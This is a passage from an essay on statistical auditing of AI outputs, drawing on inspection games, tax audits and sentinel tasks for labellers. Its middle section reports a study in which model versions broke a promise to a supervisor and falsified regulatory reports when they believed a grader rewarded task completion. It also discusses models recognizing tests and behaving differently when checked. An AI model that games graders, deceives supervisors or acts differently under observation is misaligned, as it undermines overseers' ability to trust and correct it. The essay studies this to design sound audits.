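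Deterrence therefore changes where the labels should go. If attackers can choose the band and gain equally from harm in each, they will choose the one with the lowest probability of being labelled. If their gains differ, Avenhaus says inspectors should put more effort where attackers gain more from violations, and expect violations to concentrate there. A band where nobody has ever found harm could need many labels, whereas the square-root rule would give it few.

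Announcing the plan can help too. In one of Avenhaus's models, inspections sometimes raise false alarms. If the inspector and the inspected state choose simultaneously, the state sometimes violates the treaty, but it complies if the inspector first commits publicly to a strict enough plan. A company could announce how often it samples each band without revealing which outputs fall in which band, but the draw itself has to stay unpredictable.

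### How taxpayers respond

Tax audits provide good evidence that checks change behaviour. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) used randomly selected US audits to measure what taxpayers did afterwards. The later increase in payments was worth at least three times the revenue from the original audit. According to a summary by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, audited taxpayers paid more for at least 14 years. Random selection mattered because taxpayers the agency had chosen as suspicious might have changed their behaviour for other reasons.

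Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) say the standard economic model of tax evasion gives limited guidance on how an audit affects later reporting. They also note that most studies of random audits involved face-to-face meetings, and that researchers have studied audits by letter less. Findings from tax audits may not apply to an AI audit at all if users never find out that somebody labelled their conversations.

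This kind of response doesn't bias the audit that caused it, because the taxpayers had already filed their returns. But it does change later returns, which can make an old risk score less accurate. Henderson and colleagues compared selection rules by replaying past audits, so taxpayers couldn't react to the rules. In practice, a rule that always picks the highest predicted yield might do worse once people learn what attracts an audit.

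### Models that learn to please a grader

A language model could also behave differently when it expects a check. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether training teaches models to follow the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, rather than the people they work for. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

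In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. As training went on, the models also increasingly chose the grader's preferred option on harmless matters of coding style, while their preferences between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little.

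These results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The experiment changed what the model believed the grader wanted, but not whether it believed anyone was grading. So it doesn't show how much worse a model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, although Højmark and colleagues expect such models to be unreliable in that situation.

A random audit of ordinary logs is fairly well protected against adaptation, because the model produces its outputs before anyone knows which ones the auditor will draw. Test conversations lack this protection if the model can recognize them. If it recognized half of them and never caused harm in those, the measured harm rate would average half the true rate, and weighting couldn't correct the error.

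Two risks remain even for ordinary logs. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model trained with a flawed grader may learn to produce what looks right rather than what is right, which would lead labellers to miss harms. A company that trains its model against the monitor's scores may also remove mostly the harms the monitor detects, so that a larger share of the remaining harms falls in the low band. Each round of training is therefore a reason to collect fresh low-band labels, and the company should keep some audit labels out of training.

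### Labellers who stop looking

Labellers also respond to the outputs they are sent. In the example's low band, a labeller who marked every output harmless without reading it would be right 99.98% of the time. In most months, none of the low-band outputs sent for labelling is harmful, so the company couldn't tell this labeller from a careful one.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses this problem for labellers who see an AI system's suggested answer, which is wrong with probability p. The more effort a labeller makes, the more likely they are to correct a wrong suggestion. If they don't correct it, they submit it unchanged. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. The result also applies when pay is based on random spot checks or includes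 bonuses for agreeing with other labellers.

In their simplest example, the labeller corrects a wrong suggestion with probability e, and the effort costs e²/2. With a payment R for each correct answer, the labeller chooses e to maximize

R × (1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2,

which gives e = pR. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 tasks, an effort of 0.8 requires R = 800, although the effort itself costs only 0.32.

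Their solution is to add sentinel tasks, where the AI's suggestion is deliberately wrong and the company knows the right answer. If a share ρ of tasks are sentinels and the labeller earns a bonus b for each one they get right, the labeller chooses effort e = ρb, regardless of how accurate the AI normally is. With 10% sentinels and a bonus of 8, effort is 0.8 and the average bonus is 0.64 per task. More sentinels increase effort but leave fewer ordinary labels for the same money. With the same bonus and an added fixed fee of 1 per label, the best share in this example is about 11%.

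An auditor could mix sentinels, which are outputs already known to be harmful, into the low-band outputs sent for labelling. The auditor would hide the monitor's scores from labellers and reward them for finding the sentinels. The auditor could also use the sentinels to estimate what share of harms labellers miss. With 50 sentinels and a true catch rate of 80%, the standard error of the measured rate would be about 6 percentage points. Labellers must not be able to tell sentinels from ordinary outputs, or they may pay attention only to the sentinels.

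Yin and colleagues also adapt the difference estimator by dividing each correction by the labeller's catch rate as well as by the inclusion probability. If labellers catch 80% of errors, each one they find counts as 1.25. The estimator treats this rate as known, so if the true rate were 60%, the total correction would be a quarter too small. The catch rate also affects which outputs to label. Press worked out the best way to search for a target when a check may fail to recognize it. The selection probability should be proportional to √(p/s), where p is again the risk and s is the chance of recognizing the target. The same rule minimizes the variance of a Horvitz-Thompson audit that corrects for missed harms. At equal risk, outputs whose harms labellers catch a quarter as often should therefore be twice as likely to be sampled.

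In tests on the election survey and protein data that Zrnic and Candès used, the sentinel method cost about 80% and 70% less, respectively, than the alternatives for equally narrow intervals. The labellers' effort followed the assumed formula, so the tests don't show how real people respond to sentinels. The model also assumes that labellers never change a correct answer to a wrong one. To catch such false alarms, the company would also need sentinels known to be harmless.
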